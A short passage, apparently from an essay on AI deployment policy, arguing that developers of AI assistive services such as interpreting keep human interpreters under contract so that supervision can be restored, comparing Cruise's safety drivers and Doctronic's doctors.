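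Restoring supervision may be hardest for assistive services. Cruise could put safety drivers back in its cars, and Doctronic has a network of doctors who also see patients by video. A developer that had let its interpreters go would need months to hire and train new ones. Meanwhile, users would have to manage without help or rely on an AI that the developer no longer trusted. The developer should keep enough interpreters under contract to cover the tasks it has released, at least until it has real evidence from unsupervised use.
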